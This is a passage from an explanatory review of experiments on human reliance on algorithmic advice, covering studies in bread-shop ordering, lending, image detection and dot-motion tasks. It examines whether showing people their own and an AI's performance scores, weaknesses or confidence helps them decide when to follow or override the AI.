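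The list of features probably helps because it shows people which of their evidence the algorithm already uses. A manager who sees that it uses the weather forecast has no reason to adjust for rain, and one who sees that it doesn't use local events knows to adjust for the festival. A running score can't show this, so if it shows that the manager's adjustments have been bad on average, the manager might make all of them smaller, including the good ones.

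Evidence from real lending fits this account. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, used records from a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit over the AI's recommendations alone when they collected and used more "soft information", meaning things about a borrower that are hard to quantify. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms.

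### Overriding a system that is usually right

On a yes/no question, overriding the algorithm helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct, which is hard when the algorithm is accurate. Suppose it is right on 900 of 1,000 loan applications. An evaluator who overrides it 60 times and is right on 40 of them raises the number of correct decisions to 920. An evaluator who overrides it 300 times might catch 90 of the 100 mistakes, but would also reverse 210 correct decisions, lowering the number to 780.

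Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and algorithms assessed loan applications together. They varied the amount of information about the applicant (limited or rich) and whether evaluators could see the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, but the size of the improvement differed across the four conditions.

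In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu explains that evaluators improved on an already very accurate algorithm by correcting a relatively small set of its mistakes. Following the algorithm was usually sensible, and too much disagreement made the results worse. When a recommendation conflicted with their own view, evaluators were much more likely to override it if its stated reasons seemed inconsistent with one another or with the case, and those overrides were much more likely to improve the decision.

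Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale led them to choose better cases to disagree on, but did not make them disagree much more often. They corrected the algorithm by approving qualified applicants it would have rejected, without a significant increase in approvals of people who later defaulted.

Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not by themselves add value. This counts against the popular idea that people and AI will complement each other simply because they make decisions differently. A different opinion is useful only if there is some sign of when it is right, and the evaluators used the algorithm's inconsistencies as that sign.

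Lu's summary of a companion experiment, on the page *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, describes a similar process. When evaluators had both extensive information and explanations, their decisions led to fewer defaults than the machine's alone. The combination prompted them to rethink the case and connect new details with previously overlooked ones. Neither experiment isolates the effect of feedback, but together they show that a score would have to help people find the few good reasons to disagree with the algorithm.

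### What two overall scores leave out

Amin and colleagues argue that if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't, the AI alone will eventually outperform the human-AI team. How soon this happens depends on whether people learn to use the AI's advice better. Feedback could teach them how much weight to give their own judgment and the AI's, and how often both are wrong together.

An overall accuracy score is a start for setting the weights. A person who learns that they are right 60% of the time knows that their typical answer should get a weight of 0.41, against 0.85 for an AI that is right 70% of the time. A score for each level of confidence would be more useful. If someone is right only 60% of the time when they feel 80% sure, they have been giving those answers a weight of 1.39 instead of 0.41, and keeping them when they should have switched to the AI's answer.

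Two overall scores reveal very little about shared errors. Accuracies of 60% and 70% are compatible with all of the following:

| How the errors are related | Both right | They agree | Agreement is right | AI is right in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 30% | 30% | 100% | 57% |
| Independent | 42% | 54% | 78% | 61% |
| Often wrong together | 55% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Person right only when the AI is | 60% | 90% | 67% | 100% |

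A designer could fill this gap by also displaying the agreement rate, the share of cases on which the person's first judgment matched the AI's. The share on which both were right is then half of (agreement rate + person's accuracy + AI's accuracy − 1), and the rest of the row can be calculated from it. The agreement rate also takes few decisions to estimate. If the two accuracies are already well established, about 15 decisions are enough for the difference between 54% and 80% agreement to reach two standard errors. Checking directly whether the shared answer is right 78% or 69% of the time when the two agree would take about 160.

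Overall scores also combine different kinds of mistakes. Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake. The AI catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags half of the genuine reviews, so its overall accuracy is 70%. The person also catches 90% of the fakes but flags 70% of the genuine reviews, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Both raise so many false alarms that a review is more likely to be genuine if either of them calls it genuine. If their errors are independent, calling a review fake only when both do is right 73% of the time, so combining their two verdicts is more accurate than following the AI alone. The person could discover this only from separate scores for fake and genuine reviews. Going by overall scores alone, they would always defer to the AI.

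People who have information the algorithm lacks may benefit most from a score of their overrides. A shop manager could note a reason each time they changed the algorithm's order, and later see how the changes turned out for each reason. If adjustments for local events reduced the error and adjustments on a hunch increased it, the manager would know which to keep making. A monthly total would combine the two and might show no difference from the algorithm.

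## Does a running score beside the AI's make people rely on it more?

Scores can improve a team's decisions only if people act on them. In the bread shop study, Altintas and colleagues showed one group of participants their own running profit beside the AI's. This group trusted the AI more than people who saw no scores, but followed it about as often. In other experiments, scores changed how much people relied on a machine, but many still chose their own judgment after learning that the machine was more accurate.

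### Two running profits in a bread shop

The bread shop task is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a manager orders perishable goods before knowing how many customers will want them. Ordering too much leaves unsold loaves, and ordering too little loses sales. If *u* is the profit lost on each missed sale and *o* is the loss on each unsold loaf, the order *q* that earns the most in the long run satisfies

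P(demand ≤ *q*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*).

Good advice is worth much more when demand varies widely. Suppose a missed sale costs $3 and an unsold loaf costs $1. The manager should then order enough to meet demand on 75% of days. Every level of demand within a participant's range was equally likely, so the best order is 725 loaves with the wide range (50 to 950) and 525 with the narrow one (450 to 550). Always ordering 500 instead would reduce average daily profit by $112.50 with the wide range, but by only $12.50 with the narrow one.

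Participants knew the costs but not the range of demand, which they had to work out from experience. The AI adjusted its suggestion after each day's sales, and its last five suggestions were about 3% away from the best order. After some practice, participants ordered for five days without help, for 30 days with the AI's suggestions, and for ten more days on their own. They then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7. Their bonus was proportional to their profit, so they had a reason to take good advice.

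Altintas and colleagues recruited 642 college graduates through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analyzed the results of 609. A control group never had the AI. The other five groups all received its suggestions, with different information alongside them:

| Group | Information about the AI | Rounds in which people followed it | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
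| No explanation | general information only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why | the reasoning behind its design | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How | its calculation, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Why and how | both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Running profits | its total profit beside the person's own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Trust was 0.75 points (a little under half a standard deviation) higher with running profits than with no explanation. It was higher with both the narrow range of demand (5.23 against 4.74) and the wide one (4.48 against 3.49).

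Use of the AI differed by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance (*p* = .44). Altintas and colleagues estimated the difference at 2.7 points (standard error 3.6) after adjusting for the range of demand and for how much people trusted AI beforehand, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +10 points. The scores may have increased use modestly, but the experiment provides no good evidence that they did.

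### Did the scores improve use as well as trust?

Altintas and colleagues conclude that giving people both explanations and live scores "can significantly improve both AI usage and trust in AI", but none of their groups received both. The group with running profits did follow the AI more often than the two groups shown explanations of how it worked (*p* = .0067 and *p* = .0005). However, those two groups followed it less often than the group with no explanation, so the explanations probably caused the difference by discouraging people from following the AI. The data better support the paper's narrower conclusion that live scores raise trust without making people resist the AI.

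Changes over time give some support for an effect on use. Relative to the no-explanation group, the running-profits group's use of the AI rose by about half a percentage point per round, going from about 4 points lower to about 10 points higher on the fitted trend. A delayed effect would make sense, because a running total is not very informative in the first few rounds. However, the "why" and "why and how" groups showed nearly the same relative rise (0.4 points per round) without seeing any scores, so something else may have caused it.

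Altintas and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to see the scores. They recruited the running-profits group in September 2022, four months after the others, so the two sets of people may have differed in ways that affected their trust or behavior. Adjusting for initial trust accounts for only one such difference. The delay could have exaggerated the gain in trust or hidden an increase in use of the AI.

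Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by following the AI throughout (3% more when the range of demand was narrow and 27% more when it was wide). Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI. The running-profits group followed the AI in less than half of the rounds, even though more than nine in ten of its members saw the AI finish ahead of them, if the group was typical.

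With the narrow range, a 3% lead may have seemed too small to matter. With the wide range, where the lead was much larger, people shown running profits followed the AI in 54.8% of rounds, compared with 50.1% for those given no explanation. This is consistent with people responding to large gaps and ignoring small ones, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Altintas and colleagues report that the AI earned more than every group, but not whether people who saw running profits earned more than people who didn't. A rough calculation suggests that any gain from greater use was small. It assumes that each additional round of following the AI closes an equal share of the profit gap between people and the AI. The no-explanation group ignored the AI in about 55% of rounds, so following it in another 3% of all rounds would close about 5% of the gap and raise profit by about half a percent.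 With the wide range of demand, the same calculation gives a gain of about 2.5%.

There seems to be no published replication. A related paper, *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence Interpretability on Managerial Decision-Making*, also covers performance and is in preparation, according to Altintas's website.

Evidence from real businesses is more encouraging. In *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues ran two field experiments with managers who order stock. Managers made better orders when they were told how well the algorithm performed. This information helped most with products with lower sales and more uncertain demand, and it helped weaker managers more than stronger ones.

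Both positive and negative information about the algorithm's performance improved managers' orders, and negative information improved them more. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to compliance with the algorithm and more careful deliberation. Deliberation could improve orders without increasing reliance, so a flat rate of use in the bread shop doesn't by itself rule out better decisions. But the field experiments tested only information about the algorithm, so they can't show what managers gain from seeing their own score beside the algorithm's.

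Managers may also judge an AI's record more harshly than a traditional model's. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report that performance is the main influence on how managers treat a forecast, but that managers react more strongly to errors from an AI than to errors from a traditional model with identical performance.

### Choosing oneself after seeing the score

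*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) examines how people can know that a machine is better than they are and still choose not to use it. In its experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. Each photograph appeared for about three-quarters of a second, and about half of them contained a soldier. After answering and rating their confidence, students saw the answer from a "contrast detector", which they understood to be a program that scanned the image for signs of a person. At the end, the researchers told some students how many errors the students and the detector had each made.

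The students then chose whether to count their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. The same report describes a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, in which 67% of students ignored a machine after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

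This is in one respect a clearer test than the bread shop. A person who takes advice case by case may have good reasons to reject some of it, even from a more accurate adviser. These students had to choose one set of answers for all ten trials, so they could tell from the overall scores which choice would probably pay more.

Choosing badly cost students little money, though. If a student had made 60 errors in 200 trials and the detector had made 30, counting the student's answers would earn $3.50 on average, and counting the detector's would earn $4.25. A student might reasonably give up 75 cents for the satisfaction of being paid for their own work. It's less clear that a radiologist would make the same choice about a diagnosis.

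Low expectations of machines don't explain the result. Before starting, students who expected help from the detector predicted it would make about 14 errors in 200 trials, while those who expected help from another person predicted that person would make about 46.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes three errors behind decisions like these. In a recognition error, people don't notice that they have a choice. In an appraisal error, they misjudge how well they or the machine would do. In an action error, they know which option has the better expected outcome but choose the other one. Scores directly address appraisal errors, but they have no obvious effect on someone who already knows that the machine is better and prefers to decide alone.

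The students' written reasons suggest that both kinds of error occurred. In one experiment, 23% of participants said they trusted the detector less than themselves, which may reflect a misjudgment of its accuracy. Others wrote that they had a moral obligation to rely on themselves, or that it was fairer to be paid for their own performance. Nine of the 54 students with an automated detector (17%) gave such reasons, compared with 24 of the 55 (44%) whose adviser was another person. These students may have understood the scores, in which case their choice was an error only if the aim was to earn as many coupons as possible.

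Among students who learned that they and the detector had made about the same number of mistakes, 71% of those who relied on themselves said that switching would not earn them more. They were right, so counting every refusal to use a machine as an error would overstate the problem.

Dzindolet and colleagues report that in a later experiment, fewer students failed to use the detector when they should have if they learned about its superior performance after each trial, after all 200, or both. Feedback can therefore increase reliance and still leave many people choosing the less accurate option.

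The bread shop study did not collect the data needed to make this distinction. Altintas and colleagues asked how much people trusted the AI, but a person can come to trust an AI more and still trust themselves most. Participants who kept their own orders may have thought the AI was ahead by luck and expected to do better from then on, which would be an appraisal error. Or they may have accepted that the AI was better and still wanted to run the shop themselves. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to ask each participant whether they or the AI would earn more over the next ten rounds.

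### When people do respond to the score

In another version of the soldier task, students saw the detector's verdict before answering. They had heard at the start that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, but the figure did not affect how much they relied on the detector. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that continual feedback might have more effect than a single figure.

Later experiments found that both kinds of information matter. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 online participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI's, and could then change their answer. The researchers told some of them that the AI was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and gave the others no figure. After 20 of the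 40 cases, everyone saw their own accuracy and the AI's, which was always 80%.

The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Before the feedback, people who had been told the AI was 90% or 95% accurate switched more often than those told a lower figure or none, even though the AI's predictions were identical. Seeing an actual score weakened the effect of the stated accuracy but didn't eliminate it. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterward.

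People also relied on the AI more after seeing the scores. Their final answers agreed with it more often in all ten groups, which combined the five levels of information about accuracy with either a flat payment or a bonus for correct answers. This happened even when people had been told the AI was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%, so they did not simply rely on it less because it fell short of the claim.

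Yin and colleagues suspected that people were comparing the AI's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the AI in the first half, so nearly everyone saw that the AI's score was higher than theirs.

To test this idea, the researchers looked at people whose own score fell between the AI's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy. For example, someone who was right 70% of the time might have been told that the AI was right 60% of the time and then seen it score 80%. After the feedback, these people switched to the AI's answers more often, although they should have relied on it less if they were comparing themselves with the stated figure. Among those told 60%, the increase was 15 percentage points for people on a flat payment and 11 points for those who could earn a bonus.

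There is a simple way to estimate what such an increase is worth. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability *h* on a yes/no question, an AI is right with probability *a*, and the person switches in a fraction *s* of their disagreements, without any ability to tell which ones they should switch on. The team's accuracy is then

*h* + *s*(*a* − *h*).

For the people who had heard 60% and seen 80%, the gap *a* − *h* was less than 20 points. Switching to the AI's answer in another 15% of their disagreements would therefore raise accuracy by less than 3 points. To gain more, they would have to switch in the right cases, which the dot task tested. Yin and colleagues analyzed reliance and reported trust, but not the accuracy of people's final answers.

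The first experiment also had no comparison group without feedback, so some of these increases might have come from growing familiarity with the AI. Another experiment, with 1,042 people, provides better evidence of cause and effect. Yin and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI that was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases, then gave everyone the same AI predictions for the second 20. People who had seen a higher AI score followed the AI more often in the second half, whether they had first been told it was 50% or 90% accurate.

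This result is hard to explain if people ignore an AI's record, but even here the score may not have been the only influence. An AI that is right on 55% of cases makes different predictions from one that is right on all of them, and participants may have found some of the less accurate AI's answers implausible before they saw any score.

When people had been told that the AI was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%, those with even lower scores did not clearly increase their reliance on it, even though it had outscored them. Yin and colleagues recommend that people make some predictions alone before using an AI, so that they can compare their own score with the AI's.

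A dating prediction is either right or wrong, so people can easily compare an AI score of 80% with their own 65%. The bread shop's running total in dollars doesn't show how often the person and the AI each made the better choice. This may be why people responded to the scores in the dating task but not clearly in the bread shop task, though the experiments also differ in many other ways.

Feedback doesn't always correct both overreliance and underreliance. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), 80 students in Tel Aviv sorted faulty products from intact ones by looking at the lengths of bars on a screen. Half of them had an automated aid that was right 90% of the time, and half had one that was right 70% of the time. The researchers set the difficulty so that students working alone would be right about 80% of the time. During 200 trials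 with the aid, half of each group saw whether they had been right after every decision.

Students with the 90% aid used it too little without feedback. With feedback, they trusted it more, relied on it more and became better at telling faulty products from intact ones. Students with the 70% aid would have done better to ignore it, but they followed it to some extent even with feedback.

Students' trust in the aid predicted how much they relied on it, but their self-confidence did not. This counts against Lee and Moray's account, in which people weigh their trust against their self-confidence. The researchers suspect that students saw the task as teamwork and felt the aid should contribute, however accurate it was. All the students had received feedback during training, so the experiment compares continuing feedback with stopping it. It may therefore understate what feedback can do for people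 who have never had any.

### Feedback on the team's score

A designer might show only the team's combined result, assuming that people will notice when handing over more work improves it. Trierweiler, Wiese and Wahn tested this assumption in *The Role of Feedback in Cognitive Offloading during Human-Computer Collaboration*. Participants watched moving objects on a screen and tried to track up to six targets among them, first alone for 25 trials and then with a computer for 50. In the trials with the computer, they chose how many targets to track themselves, and the computer tracked the rest. They knew that it was 100% accurate, so handing over all six targets would guarantee a perfect score.

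Trierweiler and colleagues showed 26 participants the team's score after each trial with the computer and compared them with 26 people from their earlier study, who had done the same task without seeing a score. Both groups handed some of the work to the computer, but the group that saw the score did not hand over significantly more. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 3.83 times more likely if feedback had no effect than if it had one.

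The comparison has the same weakness as the bread shop study, because the two groups took part at different times. They scored similarly on their own, averaging 2.68 and 2.85 out of 6, which gives some reassurance that they were comparable. A larger problem is that scores with the computer's help were already close to the maximum. People who saw the running score averaged 5.84 points and people who didn't averaged 5.78, so even a perfect response to the feedback could have added only about 0.2 points.

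Participants also had little to learn from the score. They already knew that the computer was flawless, and the trials alone had shown them roughly how many targets they could follow. Any point the team lost had to be their own mistake, but someone who could reliably track two or three objects could keep doing so and lose almost no points. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who don't know whether they or an AI is more accurate.

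Trierweiler and colleagues describe two related experiments with mixed results. In one, Weis and Kunde asked people to judge whether two shapes at different angles were the same, either by rotating one in their heads or by turning it on a screen. Feedback led people to choose the more accurate method more often, but not the faster one. In the other, Grinschgl and colleagues gave people false feedback about their performance on a memory task. The false feedback changed how well they thought they could do, but not how much of the work they handed over.

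## Does the comparison help people decide case by case when to use the AI?

In their dot experiments, Liang and colleagues tested whether people would use the algorithm on harder displays and their own judgment on easier ones.

The researchers set the algorithm's accuracy at 70%, between people's scores on easier displays (about 95%) and harder ones (barely above chance). In many earlier experiments, the machine was better on every kind of case. People who sometimes overruled it may have disliked algorithms or assumed that the researchers expected them to step in now and then. In the dot task, people lose accuracy if they either never use the algorithm or always follow it.

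Liang and colleagues also used mammograms, which students sorted into cancerous and normal. To measure difficulty, the researchers first asked about 100 online workers without medical training to sort some 470 of the images by intuition. An image counted as easier if at least 70% of the workers got it right, and as harder if 50 to 65% did. The researchers discarded the images that most workers got wrong. This makes it easier to know when to use the AI than it would be in real radiology, because viewers don't realize they need help with an image that looks obvious but isn't.

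### Advice that appears automatically

Experiment 1a used mammograms, with 50 or 55 psychology students (the paper's statistics and text give different numbers). Experiment 1b used dots, with 32 students. Everyone practised on easier images only and saw the correct answer after each one, then took a test without feedback. In alternate blocks of the test, the algorithm marked half of the images with a red circle for "cancer" or an arrow for "left", and the marks were right 70% of the time. The other blocks had no marks.

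Without the marks, students were right on 89% of the easier mammograms and 92% of the easier dot displays. The marks raised those scores by only 2 or 3 points, and students mostly overruled the wrong ones. On harder images, the marks raised accuracy by 13 points for mammograms and 4 points for dots. But students scored only 59% and 60% on the marked images, and they would have scored 70% by following every mark.

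The 13-point gain probably overstates how much students used the algorithm. Liang and colleagues report in the *Supplement for the manuscript “Adapting to the algorithm”* that most students called more than 70% of the harder mammograms cancerous even in blocks without marks. Half of the images in those blocks showed cancer, compared with 70% of marked images. Someone who answered "cancer" at random on 75% of images would score 50% without marks and 60% with them, even while ignoring the marks. The dots provide cleaner evidence, as students answered "left" on 61% of the harder displays with an arrow and 46% of those without one.

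### Advice on request

In Experiment 2, 162 students did the version of the dot task in which the arrow appears only on request and can point either way. Half practised only on easier displays, and half also practised on a block of harder ones. After each test block, half of each group saw their own scores on the two kinds of display and how many times they had requested the arrow. The others saw a break screen.

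Students were clearly selective about when to request the arrow. They requested it on 40% of harder displays if they had practised on harder displays, and on 30% if they hadn't. Both groups requested it on 8% of easier displays. The median student requested it 7 times in 240 easier displays.

Students were selective about requesting the arrow, but the scores did not cause this. On average, seeing scores had no detectable effect on how often they requested it (*p* = .62), and the direction of the effect depended on how they had practised. The table gives the share of all displays on which students requested the arrow.

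| Practice | Saw their scores | Saw a break screen |
|---|---|---|
| Easier and harder displays | 27% | 21% |
| Easier displays only | 15% | 24% |

The difference in the top row could easily be chance (*p* = .15). The difference in the bottom row is harder to attribute to chance (*p* = .03), and it is in the wrong direction. Students who saw their scores used the algorithm less, although it was much better than they were on half of the displays.

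The arrow helped students on harder displays, where they were right 67% of the time when they requested it and 59% when they didn't. But they decided without it on about two-thirds of these displays, so their overall score on them was only 61%. Following the arrow on all of them would have raised it to 70%.

Students had little money at stake, though. They earned up to five Australian dollars in proportion to their score over 480 displays, so the missing 9 points were worth about 22 cents. A typical student would have had to spend another two and a half minutes waiting for arrows to load to earn that, and some may have reasonably decided not to bother.

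However, students do not seem to have weighed the costs very precisely. In a pilot with 44 people, Liang and colleagues mistakenly set the price of each request at 70% of the payment for a correct answer. At that price, following the arrow earned nothing on average, while guessing earned half the payment. Even so, 37 of the 44 requested the arrow at least once, and they used it more on harder displays.

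A better algorithm can also make people less selective. Liang, Donkin and Newell (2021), in *Is it auto or manual?*, compared algorithms that were right 70% and 80% of the time. On easier displays, where people were right about 95% of the time without help, they requested the 80% algorithm more often than the 70% one. In a second experiment, the algorithm's arrow appeared automatically after a short delay. Response times suggested at least two kinds of user, those who quickly agreed with the arrow and those who worked to combine it with what they saw. That extra work is unlikely to help on a display that looks like noise.

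### Adding the algorithm's score and a hint

Experiment 3 was designed to push students toward using the arrow on every harder display. All 65 students practised on both kinds of display, and after each block they saw the algorithm's scores as well as their own. Before the test, 33 of them also read a hint that they could get 70% of harder displays right by using the algorithm selectively on them. After each block, these 33 also saw how much higher their score on harder displays would have been if they had done so.

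| | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Requested the arrow on harder displays | 56% | 47% |
| Requested the arrow on easier displays | 17% | 11% |
| Correct on harder displays | 65% | 63% |
| Correct on easier displays | 92% | 95% |

The hint had no reliable effect on how often students requested the arrow (*p* = .19) or on accuracy (*p* = .65), but the experiment was small. Across all displays, students with the hint requested the arrow 7.5 points more often. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +19 points, so the hint could still have a substantial effect on requests. A substantial effect on accuracy seems less likely, because the small gain on harder displays came with a small loss on easier ones.

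Chance may have made the feedback less clear about the gains students missed. The sample screen in the supplement compares the student's score in a block with the algorithm's actual score in the same block, and the comparison covers only 40 harder displays. A student who followed the arrow on half of these and was right on 59% of the rest would see, in more than a quarter of blocks, that the algorithm would have done no better.

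The bonus also gave students a stronger reason to use the arrow than they had in Experiment 2. They earned two dollars for averaging at least 80% on easier displays, and another three if they also scored above 65% on harder displays in at least two of the six blocks. Someone who followed the arrow on every harder display would meet the harder-display target about 99% of the time. Only 25 of the 33 students who read the hint explaining how to reach that target met it, as did 25 of the 32 without the hint.

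The block-by-block results favor the hint a little more. Among the 50 students who passed, those with the hint exceeded 65% in 4.2 blocks on average, compared with 3.3 for those without it (*p* = .006). Students who always followed the arrow would also average 4.2. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, and Liang and colleagues made related comparisons only after seeing the data. The researchers suggest that students without the hint spent more of the early blocks experimenting.

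Students requested the arrow more often on harder displays as Experiment 3 went on, while their requests on easier ones stayed flat. They were therefore learning where the arrow was useful. It is unclear whether they learned this from the scores, because everyone saw both sets and there was no comparison group.

Students in Experiment 3 who saw both their own scores and the algorithm's, but no hint, requested the arrow on 29% of all displays. The closest comparison group, students in Experiment 2 who had the same practice but saw only their own scores, requested it on 27%. The comparison is rough because the bonus was different, but there is no sign that seeing the algorithm's scores made a difference. Similarly, in the bread shop, people who saw both running profits followed the AI about as often as people who saw neither.

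Liang and colleagues credit performance information with making people selective about when to use the AI. They count the statement that the algorithm was right 70% of the time as part of that information. This statement may well have made people more selective, but the experiments didn't test its effect, because every student in every experiment received it.

### What did students use their scores for?

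Liang and colleagues suggest that students used their scores to track their own improvement, comparing each block with the last instead of with the algorithm's performance. A student who wants to get better at spotting the motion has a reason not to ask the algorithm for the answer. The feedback in Experiment 2 may have encouraged students to compare themselves with their own past performance, because it included a table of their past scores but not the algorithm's. Some students also mentioned wanting to compete with the algorithm.

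This could explain why feedback reduced requests among students who had practised only on easier displays, since the block scores were their first measure of their performance on harder ones. Liang and colleagues call the explanation speculative, and they did not ask students how they used the scores. If this were the main problem, adding the algorithm's score and the missed gain should have helped more than it did.

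Alternatively, those students may have overestimated their own accuracy because their first score on harder displays already included any answers they had taken from the arrow. A student who saw 61% might have concluded that they were not far behind the arrow's 70%. Students who had practised on harder displays had also seen an unaided score, which averaged 53% and stayed visible in the table.

Most students don't seem to have been overconfident about the harder displays. After practising on them, but before seeing a score, students estimated how many of another 100 they would get right. Of 147 students, 102 gave an estimate lower than the score they had just achieved. Their score was better than they expected, so it gave them no reason to start using an algorithm.

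These students could probably tell which displays were hard without seeing a percentage, because the harder ones look random and people know when they are guessing. Split scores can help more when a case feels easy but people often get it wrong. Liang and colleagues did not include such cases.

Liang and colleagues suggest that some students also tested the algorithm by requesting the arrow on easier displays to see whether it matched an answer they already knew. Among the 73 students who made such requests in their first 20 displays, some saw only wrong arrows. Many of those who did still used the arrow on harder displays later. They already knew that it would be wrong 30% of the time, which may have made the early mistakes easier to accept.

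### Can people learn where an AI fails?

The algorithm in the dot task was equally accurate on both kinds of display, so students had to learn only where they themselves were weak. In practice, an AI's accuracy also varies between kinds of cases. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people learn an AI's weaknesses from experience, using a game in which players had no skill of their own to rely on.

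Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. A worker who accepted the label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer and paid nothing. Workers got feedback after every choice, so they could earn money by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

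Workers learned simple, consistent patterns in Marvin's errors well. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. The worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds realized that the color didn't matter. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two unrelated kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, or when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

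Workers also improved when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects in its weak category, as long as it made no mistakes on other objects. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects in that category and 15% of the others, workers barely improved, and the share making the best choice stayed near 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's label earns money on average only if the label is more than 80% likely to be right. Outside the weak category it was 85% likely to be right, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the versions where Marvin made no errors outside that category. A cautious worker could understand the pattern and still prefer the safe option. Seven years after *Beyond Accuracy*, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that there is still little research comparing different patterns of AI errors.

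Someone who knows where the AI is weak can tell the person using it. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. People who learned about a specific weakness performed better than people who used the AI without being told, especially in situations where it made mistakes. Their trust in the AI after using it was no lower. This fits the bird task described earlier, where a note about the AI's weak spots helped people who could do better themselves. People don't have to see dozens of mistakes before getting such a warning, but it can cover only weaknesses that someone has already found.

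People may react less strongly than researchers expect when an AI fails on easy cases. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the tool's results and bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

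Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could be chance (*p* = .16). But failures on simple diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be (*p* = .036), so again there was a difference in attitudes without a clear difference in use.

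The bids also fell less than the tool's record would justify. If participants expected it to keep failing at the rate they had seen, going from one error in ten to five in ten should have lowered their bids by 20 cents, but they fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted that they could get a good diagram from even a reliable tool. The reported averages also combine bids for simple and complex diagrams, so they can't show whether people relied on the tool selectively by bidding less for the kind of diagram it had got wrong.

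### When the AI can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

Even a student who perfectly separated the easier dot displays from the harder ones could get only 70% of the harder ones right, because nothing about the arrow indicated when it was wrong. A confidence rating can supply that information if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them completely. Sensitivity differs from calibration. An AI that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity.

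Li and Steyvers work out how accurate a team could be if the person used the AI's confidence as well as possible. Suppose the person is right with probability *h* on every case and the AI with probability *a*, and let *d* be the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured on the log-odds scale in standard deviations. The person should take the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies a better chance than *h*. The team's accuracy is then

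*h*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)],

where *r* = (log-odds of *h* − log-odds of *a*)/*d* − *d*/2. Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person rejects, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong answers that they reject. The first part of the formula counts the rejected cases that the person gets right, and the second counts the correct answers they accept from the AI.

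To test the idea, Li and Steyvers asked 110 online participants to watch three-second animations of colored dots and pick the most common of four colors. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. Each participant worked with one of five AIs for 100 animations. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants were right 55% of the time on average. The predictions below use that figure for *h*.

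| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | Team accuracy predicted by the formula | Team accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

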